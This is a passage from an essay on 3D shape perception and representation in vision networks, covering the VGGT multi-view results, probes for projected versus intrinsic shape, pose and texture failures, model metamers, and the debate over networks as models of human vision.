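*Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) used a task of finding the odd one out among three pictures. Two showed the same object from different directions, and the third showed a different object. Some objects were everyday things like chairs, and others were abstract shapes, where knowing the category doesn't help.

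On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, more than 300 people averaged 78.9 and DINOv2 scored 28.5. VGGT, a network trained to predict depth and camera positions from sets of pictures of the same scene, scored 83.0, not significantly different from the human average. The researchers didn't train VGGT on the task. They gave it the pictures in pairs and picked the one whose pairs produced the least confident depth estimates as the odd one out, since pictures of two different objects shouldn't fit together as views of one scene.

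VGGT's input comes from a DINOv2 encoder, which Bonnen and colleagues describe as frozen. If the encoder is frozen, its features must already contain enough information to match shapes at a human level, because later layers can't add information about the pictures. DINOv2's low score would then mean that its features hold this information in a format that a direct comparison of activations doesn't reveal, not that they discard it.

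The two networks' tasks also differed somewhat. DINOv2 processed each picture alone, and the researchers compared the results afterwards, while VGGT processed two pictures together and could compare them itself. In Green's terms, DINOv2 could show at most weak constancy here, whereas VGGT could also register that two views belonged to the same object.

### An object's own shape and its shape in the image

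An encoder could keep an object's own shape, its projected shape, or both, the same options as in the dispute over how humans see a tilted plate. There is good evidence that encoders keep view-dependent information. Distances from the camera, the directions of surfaces relative to it, and the camera's movement all depend on the view, and probes can recover each from at least some encoders.

The evidence about an object's own shape is less direct. *Multi-View Foundation Models* reports a probe that predicts which way each surface faces, using one frame of reference for all the pictures. In that frame, a tabletop faces the same way in every picture, however the camera tilts. But the probe combines information from several views through self-attention, so the probe itself may work out part of the shared frame.

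A cleaner test would vary the two shapes separately. For a flat object tilted backwards by an angle *t* and seen from far enough away,

projected ratio of height to width = own ratio × cos *t*

and four pictures are enough to show the idea:

| Picture | Own ratio | Tilt | Projected ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Circle, head-on | 1 | 0° | 1 |
| Circle, tilted | 1 | 60° | 0.5 |
| Wide ellipse, head-on | 0.5 | 0° | 0.5 |
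| Tall ellipse, tilted | 2 | 60° | 1 |

A feature for an object's own shape should have the same value for both circles but different values for the tilted circle and the wide ellipse. A feature for projected shape should do the opposite. If simple probes could read both features from one layer, and still worked at tilts not in their training images, the encoder would retain information about both shapes. The probes must be simple because a flexible probe could compute the object's own shape from its projected aspect ratio and tilt.

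Researchers would then have to change each feature inside a vision-language model and ask the model whether a round lid would fit a photographed plate and what outline someone would draw if they traced the plate in the photograph. Changing the feature for own shape should affect the answer about the lid but not the one about the outline. Changing the feature for projected shape should affect the answer about the outline, and might also affect the answer about the lid if the model uses the outline to work out the plate's shape.

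### Unusual poses and misleading textures

A vision model can fail to recognise a familiar object when it is turned over. In *Strike (with) a Pose* (2019), Alcorn, Li and colleagues rotated 3D models of familiar objects and showed the pictures to Inception-v3, a convolutional classifier. The network recognised the objects in their usual poses but mislabelled them in 97 percent of possible poses, for example labelling an overturned school bus as a snowplough.

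The network's label changed even though the bus did not, which is evidence against constancy itself, not just the human kind. But this evidence concerns only the label. The network might not have kept a stable representation of the bus's shape, or it might have represented the shape without linking it to the word because few training images showed a bus from below. Inception-v3 is also an old network, and VGGT's results show that some newer networks can match even unfamiliar shapes across views.

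Texture creates the opposite problem, because a feature that responds to texture can stay stable across views without representing the object's shape. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues reported in 2019 that people shown a picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant usually call it a cat, whereas convolutional networks trained on ImageNet tend to call it an elephant. Elephant skin looks much the same from every side, so a researcher who found a feature that stayed constant across photographs of elephants from many angles might conclude that it represented their shape. Pictures that pair one animal's shape with another's texture would expose the mistake.

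But the texture of an elephant's skin is a property of the elephant, just as its shape is, so a network that relies on texture could still represent its surroundings. It would be identifying objects by a different property from the one people rely on, though shape is often the better guide.

### Metamers

Most tests of constancy change the picture and check whether the activations stay the same. Metamers reverse this: researchers keep the activations the same and find out how far the picture can change. The term comes from the study of human vision, where it refers to physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, made metamers for networks in five steps:

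1. Give the network a photograph, for example of a dog, and record the activations *a* of one layer.
2. Give it a picture of random noise and record the activations *a*′ of the same layer.
3. Calculate the mismatch, ‖*a*′ − *a*‖ / ‖*a*‖, which is the distance between the two vectors divided by the length of *a*.
4. Calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the mismatch, and adjust the pixels to reduce it. The network's weights stay fixed.
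5. Repeat until the activations match far better than those for two random photographs, and the network gives the new picture the same label as the original.

All the layers after the chosen one then match too, because they receive the same input. Earlier layers can still differ.

Even a perfect whiteness feature would have metamers, such as the pictures of the white mug in the sun and in the shade, so having metamers isn't a defect in a network. Generating metamers can show what else is in the set *P*ᵥ described earlier.

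Feather and colleagues asked people to sort metamers into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6 percent of the time. People recognised fewer metamers as the matched layer got deeper. For the last layers of all ten standard vision networks, they did little better than guessing, and many of the metamers looked like noise. The same problem occurred in networks trained without labels and in networks trained on images with altered textures to make them rely more on shape.

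Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist tiny changes designed to mislead it, made the metamers easier to recognise, but metamers from late layers were still harder to recognise than photographs. When people couldn't recognise a network's metamers, other networks usually couldn't either. Feather and colleagues conclude that each network has its own invariances in addition to those its task requires.

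If that is right, a picture adjusted to satisfy several networks at once should look more natural, because it can't depend on the peculiarities of any one of them. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* by switching to a different network every few steps while adjusting the pixels. Late-layer metamers for a single network remained unrecognisable. Metamers for four convolutional networks together were recognisable, but those for four ordinary vision transformers were not. This suggests that transformers haven't removed the problem, but Lukas and colleagues measured recognisability by whether networks labelled the pictures correctly, so the result still needs checking with people.

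The search method also affects which of a network's invariances are found, so metamers alone give a one-sided impression of them. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a different method, which finds pictures much further from the original than metamers are. When it was applied to late layers of standard networks, other networks recognised the resulting pictures far more often than they recognised metamers. These layers are therefore invariant to some changes that leave a picture recognisable, as well as to changes that turn it into apparent noise.

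Unrecognisable metamers are strong evidence that a network's invariances differ from human ones, but weaker evidence that its features represent nothing in the world. A late feature could reliably track dogs in photographs and still respond to specially constructed noise that no camera would record. By the standard of the network's training, that response would misrepresent the noise as a dog. Someone could reply that the feature never stood for dogs, only for a pattern that dogs share with some kinds of noise, which is the disjunction problem again. Metamers don't settle which description is correct, but they are actual cases where the two differ.

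### Vision unlike ours

Results like these are part of a wider argument about whether neural networks are good models of human vision. In *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (2023), Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues criticised ranking networks by how well they predict brain activity or behaviour, because a network can predict well while relying on different features from the brain. In ordinary photographs, for example, shape and texture are correlated, so a network that relies on texture might predict the responses of a brain that relies on shape. Bowers and colleagues called for experiments that vary one factor at a time, and argued that networks explain very few of psychologists' findings from such experiments.

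The metamer experiments support the criticism of rankings. The first five networks Feather and colleagues tested included those ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark for predicting brain responses, yet people could barely recognise the late-layer metamers of any of the five.

In published replies, Golan and colleagues argued that neural networks can be used to express many different hypotheses about vision, so the failure of some networks doesn't refute the whole approach. Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos added that networks change quickly and that today's limitations often disappear. Bonnen and colleagues, for example, cite Bowers and colleagues as evidence of a gap in three-dimensional perception, then close that gap on one demanding task.

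Matching human accuracy doesn't show that VGGT works as people do. When Bonnen and colleagues grouped the trials, VGGT's confidence correlated with human accuracy at 0.83, and the depth of the layer at which the right answer stabilized correlated with human reaction time at 0.80. After controlling for confidence, the correlation with reaction time was only 0.16. The researchers acknowledge that the match in timing may arise because hard trials require more processing from any system. People also move their eyes while comparing objects, and VGGT doesn't. Bowers and colleagues could reasonably ask for experiments in which the two kinds of processing would produce different results.

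Bowers and colleagues dispute the claim that networks see the way people do. Even if they are right, networks could still represent the world, because none of Harding's three criteria for representation involves a comparison with people. A network could judge distance by cues that people never use, rely on that estimate to answer questions, and make mistakes when the cues mislead it. Such a network would be a poor model of human depth perception, but its internal state could still represent distance.
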